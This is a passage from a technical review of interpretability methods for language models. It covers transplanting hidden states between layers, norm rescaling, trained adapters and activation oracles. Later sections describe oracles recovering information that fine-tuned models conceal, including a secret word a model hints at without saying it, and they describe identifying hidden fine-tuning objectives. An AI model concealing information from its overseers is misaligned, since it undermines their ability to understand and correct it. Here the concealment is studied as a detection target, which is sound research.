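Unlike the rescue rates, these scores don't depend on picking the best layer pair for each question. But the baseline model had no training on the task, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning and not from access to later layers. A separate experiment avoids this confound by training tiny models from scratch on arithmetic. A one-layer transformer scored 83.8%, a two-layer transformer scored 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention scored 93.8%.

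In the Mozart example, the module learned to supply the last token at layer 6 with information mainly from layers 27 to 30 at "mother". Late states evidently contain information that an early layer can use. But the module's trained matrices can convert that information into a form suited to layer 6, so the module's success doesn't show that layer 6 can use an unmodified state from layer 30.

### Feeding the last layer's state back as input

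In latent reasoning, a model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input embedding instead of writing out each reasoning step. This moves the state across the largest possible gap between layers. COCONUT (2024) trains a model to reason this way.

In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared final hidden states with embeddings in Llama 3.2 1B on grade-school math problems. The two sets had different means and variances and occupied clearly separate regions. The first layers learned to process only embeddings during pretraining, which the researchers suggest may explain COCONUT's limited performance.

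One solution converts the late hidden state into a probability for each token, then averages all token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The result always lies within the range of normal embeddings. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar projection because feeding raw states back degraded the generated text. If the goal is to describe a hidden state, however, this correction could remove the information a researcher wants, since it keeps only what affects the next-token probabilities.

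A fixed matrix can make the correction without training. *SkillMem* (2026) describes how this works in LatentMAS, a system in which several models exchange hidden states. Each token has a vector in the unembedding matrix and another in the input embedding matrix, and LatentMAS calculates the linear map that best turns the unembedding vectors into the input vectors. *LaTER* (2026) also maps final states into the input space without training. Strong reasoning models could feed these mapped states back as input for several steps before returning to text, but a fixed number of steps was unreliable, so the method stops when the state's next-token prediction meets certain conditions, such as when its uncertainty crosses a threshold.

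In *Fill the GAP*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the norm mismatch in Monet-7B, a vision-language model that feeds its final states back as input to serve as "visual thoughts". Even after the final normalization, these states were about 4.7 times as long as image-patch embeddings and 290 times as long as text-token embeddings, because the normalization's learned multipliers make them much longer.

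These two ratios also imply that image embeddings have roughly 60 times the norm of text embeddings, assuming the normalized final states have similar norms at both kinds of token. The model handles both in the same prompt, so a large difference in input norm is not necessarily harmful, at least when the model has trained on it.

Miao and colleagues then rescaled each fed-back state to the average length of the image embeddings, without further training. Accuracy rose from 70.75% to 71.63% on a test of high-resolution image perception and from 61.30% to 63.30% on visual math problems. This suggests that the extra length does some harm, but the gains are small and the researchers give no error ranges. Monet had also been trained with its oversized states, so it may have adapted to them.

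*LIFE-VLR* (2026) found that the final normalization had even less effect. It compared two versions of a 3-billion-parameter visual reasoning model, one that fed back its final hidden state from after the normalization and one that fed it back from before. Their average performance was nearly the same.

They also checked how much the content of the states mattered. With eight latent positions, accuracy was 50.8% when repeating a state from the example itself, 48.8% with a state from another image rescaled to the same norm, and 48.4% with zeros. The model could still see the original image and question in every case, so it could answer many questions without using the inserted states.

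## Rescaling the inserted vector in a frozen model

Rescaling is the cheapest correction for a misplaced state, because it changes one number and requires no training. Let s be the vector to insert, t the placeholder's own state at the target layer, and s′ the vector that replaces t. Researchers mostly use one of four rules:

| Rule | Formula | Effect on the norm of s |
|---|---|---|
| No change | s′ = s | Keeps it |
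| Constant multiplier | s′ = αs, with one α for all vectors | Keeps differences in relative length between vectors |
| Norm matching | s′ = ‖t‖ · s/‖s‖ | Discards it and uses the placeholder's norm |
| Searched scale | s′ = α(s) · s/‖s‖, where α(s) is the candidate with the best score | Discards it and uses whichever length scores best |

A sensible constant is the typical norm at the target layer divided by the typical norm at the source layer. For a move from layer 40 to layer 5 of GPT-2 XL, that would be about 0.21. An unusually long layer-40 state would then still be unusually long at layer 5, whereas norm matching would erase the difference. Norm matching also depends on the placeholder, and one at the first position would be a bad reference because that position has massive activations.

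All four rules preserve the direction of s, so the choice between them matters only once the next attention block adds its update. Preserving the direction also preserves the relative sizes of the coordinates. If one massive coordinate accounts for 99% of a state's squared norm, the other coordinates combined have only a tenth of the target norm after norm matching.

The methods below leave the model frozen and replace t with the rescaled vector. Methods that train the model sometimes learn the multiplier, or add the rescaled vector to t instead.

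### Does the norm carry meaning?

Norm matching would lose information if the norm of a hidden state encoded something about the text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the raw hidden state, the state divided by its norm, or the norm alone. Probes on the normalized states were nearly as accurate as probes on the raw ones, and probes on the norm alone were close to chance.

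Norm matching therefore loses little information about concepts like these. The result is most convincing for Gemma-2-9B, whose norms varied a lot between texts at most layers. In the Llama and Qwen models, norms varied less in the middle and later layers, so they could carry less information. In addition, a linear probe on a single number can detect only a steady trend, so it would miss a concept that made some norms unusually large and others unusually small.

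The norm still affected how well the models wrote. Aparin and Gaintseva steered the models by turning each token's state toward a concept at 75% of the model's depth, with the formula

y = βr(γe + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here r is the original norm, e is a unit vector for the concept, and v is a unit vector along the part of the state orthogonal to e. γ sets how closely the new state points toward the concept, and β rescales its length. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity (lower is better) by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the steered behavior changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across all β values tested.

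Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has too little room for other information. Under the formula, if the state originally had no component along the concept, steering at γ = 0.7 with β = 1 reduces the rest of the state to 71% of its original length. With β = 1.2, it is 86%. Simply adding the concept vector leaves the rest at full length and increases the total norm by 40%. Addition also preserved fluency better at high strength than norm-preserving steering did. Since 1.2 was the largest β they tried, the best value may be higher.

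The extra length might help by making it harder for later updates to displace the rest of the state. Matching the usual norm is therefore a reasonable default for a transplant, but not necessarily the best choice. The 20% increase won't necessarily suit a transplant either, since steering changes every token and a transplant usually changes only the placeholder.

### Describing a direction that has no length

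Some vectors, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), have no original norm to preserve. An SAE is a small network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally represents one concept. A feature's strength varies from token to token, so a researcher who inserts one into a prompt to describe it has to choose the vector's length.

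In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) inserted scaled SAE feature directions into a frozen model, mainly Gemma 2B, and had it explain them. Their prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X" and starts the model's reply with "The meaning of the word "X" is". They replaced the state of "X" at layer 2 with the feature direction multiplied by a chosen scale, and the model completed the definition. Inserting the direction at layer 0 or in the input embedding also worked.

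The scale made a large difference:

- If it was too small, the model gave a range of contradictory definitions.
- At a suitable scale, it described the concept.
- If it was too large, it gave generic definitions, such as a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific".

The failure at small scales matches what the algebra predicts for an undersized state. At scale zero, the feature is gone, so any definition comes from the prompt. At large scales, later layers may be unable to change the vector enough to turn a bare direction into something the model can define, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

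Reading the output at every scale is slow, so Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a way to choose one automatically. Their first measure, self-similarity, is the cosine between the feature direction f and the last prompt token's state at layer 16:

self-similarity = cos(h_last, f)

Self-similarity measures how much of the inserted vector reaches the last token, from which the answer begins. Some trace of the feature should reach that position if the model has picked it up, but this doesn't show that the model can put the feature into words. As the scale increased, self-similarity kept rising after the definitions had become generic, so its maximum was at too large a scale. This makes sense because attention can copy a longer vector's direction to the last token at more layers.

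The method often failed on features whose self-similarity was low at every scale. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a value above roughly 0.01 generally indicated success, though the right threshold differed between layers. Gemma 2B's states have 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A single value near the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the feature reached the last token. Comparing it with the value at scale zero would be more informative.

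The second measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Low entropy means the model strongly favors a few tokens. Entropy tended to rise at large scales, which helped detect generic answers. It often had a local minimum between scales 30 and 50, near the best definition, but its overall minimum was usually at a smaller scale, sometimes zero. A model can be confident about how to begin a definition without any information about the feature.

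Since self-similarity favors scales that are too large and entropy favors scales that are too small, Kharlapenko and colleagues combined them. They normalized both measures and calculated

composite = w · self-similarity − (1 − w) · entropy

where w sets their relative weight. They report that the composite put the best scale among its top three much more often than either measure alone, without tuning w extensively.

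They evaluated the method on half of the layer-6 features in a public SAE for Gemma 2B, leaving out those with low self-similarity. For each feature, they generated 32 definitions at scales from 0 to 200. Llama 70B then judged whether the definitions agreed with a label that GPT-3.5 had written from a few texts that strongly activated the feature. Agreement was about 51% when the judge received all 32 definitions and 54% when it received only the composite's top three. The 32 definitions include those three, so the larger set had at least as many correct definitions, and the bad ones probably made the judge less accurate.

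The researchers then checked 100 of the features for which the judge had found disagreement with the full set. They counted the results twice, once accepting a definition that gave the general meaning and once using a stricter standard.

| Result | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own definition was correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the GPT-3.5 label was correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both were correct | 30 | 29 |
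| Both were correct, but the definition was outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both were wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature was hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

The judge evidently missed many cases of agreement, so 51% and 54% are probably too low. The model's own definitions were correct for 68 features under the lenient standard, compared with 44 for the labels. Under the strict standard, the two were about equal, at 59 and 60. The labels were also a weak baseline, since they came from an older model that had read only a few examples.

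The composite worked fairly well on these features. If the other correct definitions were all in the top three, it found a correct one for 63 of the 68 features in the lenient count and 49 of the 59 in the strict count.

Most of the difference between the two standards comes from features that represent a particular word or spelling. One feature was active almost only on the word "compile", but the model described the word's broader meaning. Another was active on words beginning with "Char", and one of the model's definitions was about giving, apparently because of "charity". A second prompt asking the model to repeat "X" exactly recovered some of these tokens. The first prompt asked for a meaning, so changing the scale couldn't have fixed this problem.

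### Amplifying differences and feed-forward outputs

The difference between two hidden states also has no usual norm as a state in its own right. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used such differences to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on. Their method, the activation difference lens, runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts. For each of the first five token positions, it averages the difference between their middle-layer states:

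δ_j = average of (fine-tuned state at position j − original state at position j)

Features that the two models share largely cancel out, which leaves what fine-tuning added. The researchers insert λδ_j at the last token of a prompt of repeated words, like the one in the "CEO" example, and record the most likely next tokens. A language model chooses the multiplier λ for each vector, and the method combines the results from several prompts.

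They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and type of fine-tuning. One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences, and its tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

Minder and colleagues also added αδ_j to every token's state while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary questions. They used a binary search, with a language model as judge, to find the largest α that still gave coherent text. The answers resembled the fine-tuning data, even though the questions were unrelated to it. Unlike in a search for the best description, coherence here only sets an upper limit on α.

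They then gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five further questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent with 50 questions but no access to the differences did so for 39%. This is good evidence that the differences carry information about the training. It doesn't show how much tuning λ helped, because the agent received the transplant, logit lens and steering results together, and the comparison didn't include a fixed multiplier.

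*Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) amplifies the outputs of feed-forward blocks before inserting them. Patchscopes could often describe the residual stream before and after such an output was added, but almost never the output itself. Jacobi and Niv tried multipliers of 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and some values in between, and inserted the amplified output either at the layer it came from or at layer 0.

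For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers" at layer 5, the description changed from "Chemical Compound" at a multiplier of 3 to "Rock band" at 9 and "Band from California" at 12. At layer 1, the description for "Future" in "Back to the Future" was originally a definition of the future, but with a multiplier of 9 it described the 1985 film.

Jacobi and Niv argue that the features in feed-forward outputs are too weak for the model to interpret. The problem may simply be their small norm. A feed-forward output is an update, so it is much shorter than the residual stream vector it is added to. If it is a tenth as long, inserting it at the same layer gives a norm ratio of about 0.1, and multiplying it by 10 restores the usual length. The multipliers of 9 to 15 in their successful examples would fit updates 7% to 11% as long as the stream vector, but the paper doesn't report the norms needed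 to confirm this.

Restoring the usual length can't explain Jacobi and Niv's results on complete hidden states. At layers 4 and 5, the state at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" produced a description of Barack Obama. Tripling the state produced a description of an ancient Greek king, a layer or two earlier than the unscaled state did. If the state was patched into the same layer it came from, it already had about the right norm, and tripling made it too long. The extra length could have stopped later layers from replacing weak information about Alexander with information about a more familiar leader. But this is one example, and Jacobi and Niv tried many multipliers to find cases that worked.

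### Fluent descriptions and true ones

A search over scales always returns a result, even when the model can't decode the vector. If the score rewards fluency, confidence or plausibility, the search will select the most convincing text, whether or not it is true. In the SAE experiment, one feature related to "Sara" and "trace" had high self-similarity, but neither prompt produced a correct description.

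The strength of this objection depends on what information the search could use and how the researchers checked the result. Kharlapenko and colleagues selected scales without using the texts that activate a feature, then compared the definitions with those texts. Minder and colleagues treated the purpose of the fine-tuning as unknown, then graded the agent's final answer against the actual purpose. A preference for coherent text could not have produced the right answer in either case, so these successes are evidence of real information.

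The objection is much stronger against the automatic selection in *Superscopes*. Jacobi and Niv scored the descriptions with a sentence-similarity model and counted a cosine of at least 0.3 as a success. A similarity score needs a reference text, and if that text is the source phrase or a known description of it, the search favors what the researcher already expects. Their larger comparison also gave Superscopes several multipliers at each layer, while ordinary Patchscopes had only a multiplier of 1, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

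A fairer test would choose the scale on vectors whose content is known, then keep it fixed for new ones. Researchers who need a separate scale for every vector could run the same search on random directions and on states from unrelated texts. If the search produces equally convincing descriptions for those, its score is little evidence of faithfulness. Agreement across scales is not enough to show faithfulness either, because the generic definitions of SAE features also persisted at large scales.

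### What rescaling repairs when layers are missing

Researchers can also test rescaling on pruned models, where they measure performance instead of judging a description. Layer pruning deletes some of a model's layers to reduce the compute it needs, so the next remaining layer receives states from too early in the model. Researchers can calculate the correction from the norms in the original model and measure how much performance the pruned model recovers. Unlike in a late-to-early transplant, the states' norms are usually too small rather than too large, every token is affected, and the deleted layers' computation is missing.

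The simplest correction multiplies every state by the same number. *Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates this number by dividing each coordinate's average absolute value after the deleted layer by its average absolute value before it, then averaging the ratios across coordinates. Deleting 7 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B raised the average perplexity on three text collections from 8.5 to 58.4, and the multiplier reduced it to 37.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which makes the improvement look larger at such high values. The multiplier reversed a little under a quarter of the increase in loss.

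LinearPatch uses a separate multiplier for each coordinate. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, attribute the drop in performance to mismatched magnitudes where the layers are missing. For coordinate k, they define

d_k = Σ|h_k after the deleted layers| / Σ|h_k before them|

with both sums taken over many tokens in the original model. Massive activations cause a problem here, because a few tokens can determine the ratio for everyone else. LinearPatch therefore first applies a Hadamard transform, a fixed rotation that spreads a large value in one coordinate across all of them. It calculates the multipliers in the rotated coordinates, applies them and rotates back:

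h′ = h H D Hᵀ

Here h is a row vector, H is the Hadamard matrix and D has the multipliers on its diagonal. The rotation does nothing by itself, since H and Hᵀ cancel out. Chen and colleagues separated the contributions in Llama 2 7B after deleting 9 of its 32 layers:

| Model | Average perplexity | Question-answering performance retained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.7 | 100% |
| Layers deleted, no correction | 56.1 | 80.3% |
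| Multipliers without the Hadamard transform | 33.7 | 83.6% |
| Full LinearPatch | 30.3 | 84.1% |
| LinearPatch with further training of the patch | 19.6 | 88.2% |

Scaling accounts for about 87% of LinearPatch's improvement in perplexity and 86% of its improvement in question answering, and the Hadamard transform accounts for the rest. Multiplying all the values of d by a further constant made the model worse, which suggests that matching the original magnitudes was close to the best scale.

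But the results don't support the claim that mismatched magnitudes cause most of the damage. Deleting the layers lowered the model's question-answering performance by 19.7 points, and LinearPatch recovered 3.8 of them without training, about a fifth. It did better when five layers were missing from Llama 3 8B, raising retained performance from 90.8% to 94.2% and so recovering just over a third of the loss. These figures may overstate the effect of correcting the state's length, because multiplying each coordinate by a different number also changes its direction.

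Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, tested how much more a full matrix could repair. They found the matrix W that brings hW as close as possible to the state the original model would have had after the deleted layers. Unlike a set of multipliers, W can move information from one coordinate to another. They compared it with LinearPatch after deleting 7 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B:

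| Correction | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,398 | 42.6% |
| One multiplier per coordinate | 127 | 50.5% |
| Multipliers with the Hadamard transform | 66 | 53.3% |
| Full matrix | 28 | 60.0% |
| Original model, no layers deleted | 8.5 | 67.8% |

LinearPatch recovered 42% of the lost accuracy, and the full matrix recovered 69%. The Hadamard transform helped more here than in Llama 2, but its benefit was inconsistent. With 11 layers deleted, LinearPatch scored 52.4% with or without the transform, and with a different method for choosing which layers to delete, it did slightly better without it.

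Magnitude correction can also reduce accuracy. After Yun and colleagues deleted 13 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, the better version of LinearPatch lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 35.7%. The full matrix reached only 44.8%, compared with 71.2% for the original model.

The matrix's advantage in Llama 3.1 8B comes from more than correcting direction. The researchers fitted it to reproduce the output of the deleted layers, so it also replaces part of their computation. In a transplant, this would make it harder to distinguish translating a state for another layer from adding information that the state did not yet contain.

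## Training the model or an adapter to accept inserted states

Rescaling corrects only a state's length, while training can also correct its offset and direction. Comparing simple trained corrections with complex ones helps show which of these matter. Some researchers train an adapter that changes the state before insertion and leave the language model frozen. Others fine-tune the model that reads the state.

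### An adapter for a frozen model

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained adapters on vectors that already had descriptions, mostly SAE features with labels written by a language model. They scaled each vector to length 1, passed it through the adapter and replaced the placeholder's embedding with the result. They then prompted the model for the placeholder's meaning and trained the adapter to maximize the probability of the known label. Inserting at the embedding also rules out placeholder contamination.

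They compared several adapters on layer-19 features from Llama 3.1 8B. Here α is a single trained number, b is a trained offset, U and V are thin matrices (64 columns each), and W is a full matrix:

| Adapter | Trained parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
| Scale: αh | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and offset: αh + b | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, offset and rank-64 matrix: αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.62 |
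| Full matrix and offset: Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The loss is the average negative log-probability of a label token. A loss of 4.83 means the model gave correct tokens a typical probability of 0.8%. The learned scale raised this to 1.1%, and adding the offset raised it to 17%. The scale accounts for 9% of the total improvement from no adapter to the best one, the offset for 86%, and the rank-64 matrix for 5%. In Gemma 2 9B, the scale contributed even less, lowering the loss from 5.48 to 5.45, while adding an offset lowered it to 2.01.

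These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added, and the scale might matter more once an offset is present. The test also used one scale for all vectors, so searching for a separate scale for each vector could still help.

The full matrix overfitted badly, with a loss of 0.64 on the training features and 1.74 on validation. The features point in almost all of the 4,096 available directions, so a full matrix can nearly memorize a label for each feature.

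Keeping the vector's original direction helped. With a rank-4 matrix, including αh in the adapter lowered the loss from 2.00 to 1.69. An adapter with only a scale and an offset can't rotate its input, yet its loss was within 0.17 of the best. The model must therefore already be able to use many layer-19 directions when they are inserted at the embedding layer.

### What the offset does

The offset is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about a particular feature. It might repair a mismatch by moving the vector closer to what the first layers normally receive. It might also work like a prompt by changing what kind of answer the model gives. The frozen model tends to write dictionary definitions, whereas the labels are short phrases such as "references to specific locations", so an offset that only shifted the model to this style would reduce the loss a lot.

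To test this, Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, then varied the length of the vector before it entered the adapter. The last column gives the share of cases in which a short text written to fit the description activated the feature.

| Length of the input vector | Descriptions in capitals | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28% |
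| 1.3 | 99% | 41% |
| 2.1 | 80% | 43% |
| 3.4 | 17% | 39% |
| 5.5 | 1% | 25% |

Short vectors produced descriptions in the trained style but with little correct content. Long vectors disrupted the style and also made the content worse. For a feature about functions that respond to events in a program, the model correctly described event handling at length 1.3 but described a preposition at 5.5.

The offset also changes what scaling does. Without an offset, the first attention block reads nearly the same input at any length. With an offset, it reads Norm(αsv + b), where v has length 1 and s is the injection scale. If v and b are at right angles, the angle θ between this sum and the offset is given by

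tan θ = αs / ‖b‖

Changing s therefore changes the direction the block reads, and not just how strongly the vector resists later updates.

The trained descriptions were better in content as well as style, though by less than the loss suggests. On the layer-19 features, 30.1% of the texts written from the untrained model's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 46.1% of those written from the descriptions produced with the scale-and-offset adapter. For the original labels, together with five paraphrases of each, the figure was 41.1%. Every method had six candidate descriptions per feature, and the researchers scored the chosen one on fresh texts, so luck in choosing a candidate did not inflate these scores.

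Results on a second dataset make it less likely that the offset mainly corrects a layer mismatch. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "Tell me about" followed by one of 49,637 Wikipedia topics, took the last token's layer-19 state and subtracted the average over all topics. They checked whether the resulting description was closer to the correct topic than to any other. The untrained method succeeded for 1.3% of topics, and an adapter with a scale and an offset succeeded for 79.4%. But adapters of the same kind trained on SAE features succeeded for only 8% to 9%, even though the SAE features and the topic vectors came from the same depth of the same model.

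A general repair should have carried over between the datasets. The offset instead seems largely to determine which aspect of a vector the model reports. Useful further controls would be to replace the learned offset with the average token embedding and to give the untrained model written examples of the desired labels.

The full matrix did best on the topic vectors, at 93.7%. More than 90% of the vectors' variance lies in about 200 dimensions, so the matrix could memorize much less. But it transferred poorly to the SAE features, where it scored 22.1%, worse than with no training.

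The offset also makes unfaithful descriptions more convincing. When the topic adapter received a vector of zeros, Llama described "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Qwen 2.5 7B, with its own adapter, described a British rock band. If the model can't read a state, an adapter with an offset may still produce a specific topic that looks like a finding. Comparing each description with the output for a zero vector can catch some of these cases with little extra compute.

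### One adapter for many source layers

Pepper and colleagues also trained a single scale-and-offset adapter on features from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, without giving it the layer each feature came from. They compared it with 32 separate adapters, each trained and tested on one layer. On a more lenient score than before, the shared adapter reached 65.7%, the separate ones 64.7% and the untrained method 41.0%.

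The shared adapter had far more training examples, which may explain its small advantage. Still, these vectors evidently don't need a separate correction for each layer. Scaling every vector to length 1 had already removed any differences in norm between layers. The researchers suggest that meanings keep much the same directions across layers, but note that the offset may simply act as a prompt that works equally well for every layer. Full matrices for several Qwen 2.5 models also worked across the middle half of the layers without a layer number as input.

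SAE features, however, are easier inputs than ordinary hidden states, because a hidden state combines many concepts with the layer's average activation and sometimes contains massive activations. Subtracting the average from the topic vectors had already removed another part of the mismatch.

To test ordinary states, the researchers used 500 two-step questions such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". The model could answer each question immediately and could also identify the intermediate entity, here Plato. They took states from every layer at about 20 token positions and generated ten descriptions for each state, or roughly 6,400 per question. At least one description named the intermediate entity for 91.0% of the questions with the topic adapter and 56.4% without training.

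With that many attempts, the rate per description is more informative. Among questions where both methods succeeded at least once, 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions named the entity, compared with 0.38% of those from the untrained method. The adapter therefore also helps with ordinary states, including those from layers other than layer 19, the only layer it trained on. An adapter trained on SAE features found the entity for only 66.4% of the questions. It often described the current token instead, as many of its training labels did.

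The test doesn't establish that the state already represented Plato. The state could have represented only *The Republic*, and the layers after insertion could have supplied Plato's name, as in the "Cape Town" example. Repeating the test with the book's title in a sentence that doesn't ask about the author would show how often this happens.

### From LatentQA to norm-matched addition

Fine-tuning adapts the reading model to the inserted vectors instead of adjusting the vectors. Pepper and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices, and found that it made little difference on the topic vectors and another set of SAE features. The fine-tuned model identified 81.6% of topics, compared with 82.9% for a frozen model with a full-matrix adapter. On the other set, it scored 62.3%, compared with 59.2% for a scale and an offset.

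Researchers usually fine-tune the model so that it can answer many different questions about a state. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA. They trained a copy of the model on questions and answers about hidden states, which they took from halfway up the original model and substituted for placeholder states at layer 0 of the copy. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found that these two layers worked best. This is late-to-early patching across half the model, but the copy was trained on the inserted states, so the result doesn't show that a model without this training would accept them equally well. Mansuri and colleagues could not reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint, so they left it out of their comparison.

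Activation oracles extend LatentQA with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and requests to predict the words before or after the token a state came from. The prompt also gives the source layer's number. Instead of replacing the placeholder's state h, they add the inserted vector v at the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

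The two parts have equal length, so the sum points halfway between them. If the angle between h and v is φ, the sum is φ/2 away from each and has length 2‖h‖cos(φ/2). If the parts are at right angles, the sum is 45 degrees from each and about 1.41 times as long as h. If they are 60 degrees apart, it is 30 degrees from each and about 1.73 times as long.

States from early and late layers therefore enter with equal strength, whatever their original norms. The placeholder is always a question mark, so its state probably varies little between prompts and may act much like the offset in a trained adapter. Fine-tuning can adjust this state too, because LoRA also changes the layers before the insertion.

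This formula removes the need to search for a scale, which frozen models often require. In one test, a language-model agent had to work out what another model had been fine-tuned on. It received either the oracle's descriptions of activation differences or the transplant and steering results from Minder and colleagues' method. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5 with either source, close to the highest score that most of the test models allowed. Minder and colleagues' method used about 100 trial outputs per task to tune the steering strength, whereas the oracle needed no tuning and had never been trained on difference vectors.

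### Why replacement caused norms to explode

Karvonen and colleagues first tried LatentQA's replacement method. During training, the norm of the placeholder states arriving at the target layer grew to about 20 times its original size with insertion at layer 0 (the first layer's output) and 100,000 times with insertion at layer 1 (the second layer's output). The growth at layer 1 occurred in all the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, and they switched to norm-matched addition to stop it.

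They don't explain why the placeholder's norm grew. If they rescaled each replacement to that norm, training could strengthen the inserted vector by lengthening the placeholder's state, whose direction wouldn't matter because the new vector overwrote it. A vector 100,000 times too long would pass through the remaining layers almost unchanged. If the replacements kept their own length, nothing after the insertion would depend on the placeholder's norm, so the training loss wouldn't penalize a large one. When the vector is added instead, later layers still read the placeholder's state, which limits how freely training can change it.

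Replacement can work in some setups. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers replaced the state at layer 0 with a vector of fixed length, so training couldn't strengthen the vector by lengthening the placeholder's state. The Claude oracle correctly answered 35% of questions about invented people whose attributes the source model had learned in fine-tuning, compared with about 14% for the open models. But it also differed in its base model, data and prompt format, and the researchers fine-tuned all of its weights instead of using LoRA, so replacement may have had nothing to do with its higher score.

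### Which layers a trained oracle can use

Karvonen and colleagues compared layers 0 and 1 as targets because they suspected that LoRA could more easily incorporate a vector inserted a little further from the embedding. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the training loss was about the same at both layers. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was about 10% lower at layer 1, and inserting at layer 0 reduced scores on three evaluations by 1% to 11%. They ran those evaluations only on the 70B model and didn't test layers beyond layer 1. The results favor layer 1 over layer 0 in that model, but they don't show that very early insertion is best in general.

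The oracles were trained on states from source layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth. On classification questions, all three depths worked about equally well, and so did 33% and 66%, which were not in the training data. States from 0% and 10% did much worse. They may contain less of the relevant information, and the oracles had never trained on states from such early layers. Their smaller norms are an unlikely cause, because norm matching corrects for them.

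The source layer mattered more when the oracle had to uncover something the model was hiding. On three such tasks, states from 50% depth did better than states from 75%. This isn't a general rule, though. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested every source layer on the secret-word task, in which a model has learned to hint at a word without saying it:

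| Model | Number of layers | Layers where the word was readable | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy at best trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | About 10–21 | 13 | 33% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 31–59 | 40 | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9–32 | 28 | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | About 37–58 | 51 | 38% | 35% |

The best layer ranged from 31% to 80% of the model's depth across models. In Qwen3.6-27B, states from the halfway point gave 6% accuracy, about chance for 20 words. The oracle had trained on states from that depth, so unfamiliarity can't explain the failure. Each accuracy comes from only 100 samples, so differences of a few points between neighboring layers mean little, but the differences between models are much too large to be noise.

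These results also help explain why a source depth of 50% did better than 75% in the earlier tests. Two of those three tasks used Gemma-2-9B, where the secret word becomes harder to read in the second half of the model. A researcher with a new model should therefore test several source depths on known secrets before relying on one.

A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the inserted state was unreadable. In free text, the four oracles named the secret word in 22% to 43% of cases, and most errors were generic answers such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and colleagues instead had each oracle score all 20 candidate words, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%, so the oracles had evidently extracted information about the word from many states without naming it.

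### Varying the injection strength

Torrielli and colleagues also changed the strength of the inserted vector with a multiplier s:

h′ = h + s‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The settings tested were 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, where 1 is the value used in training. If the inserted vector is at right angles to the placeholder's original state, a setting of 0.5 turns that state by 27 degrees and a setting of 1.5 turns it by 56. Over the same range, the inserted vector's share of the squared length rises from 20% to 69%.

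Taking the most common of the five answers gave almost the same accuracy as using the normal strength, for example 41.8% instead of 41.4% in Qwen3-8B and 20.8% instead of 21.7% in Gemma-2-9B. The accuracy at each strength isn't reported, so the best setting remains unknown. But if agreement was consistently higher than accuracy, the calibration errors imply that roughly 73% to 90% of the five answers agreed on average. Trained oracles therefore seem fairly tolerant of moderate changes in strength.

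Agreement across strengths was only a partial sign of correctness, because an oracle can give the same wrong answer at every strength. Correct answers tended to be more stable than incorrect ones in three of the oracles, but in Gemma-2-9B stability distinguished them no better than chance.

### Learning not to report a concept

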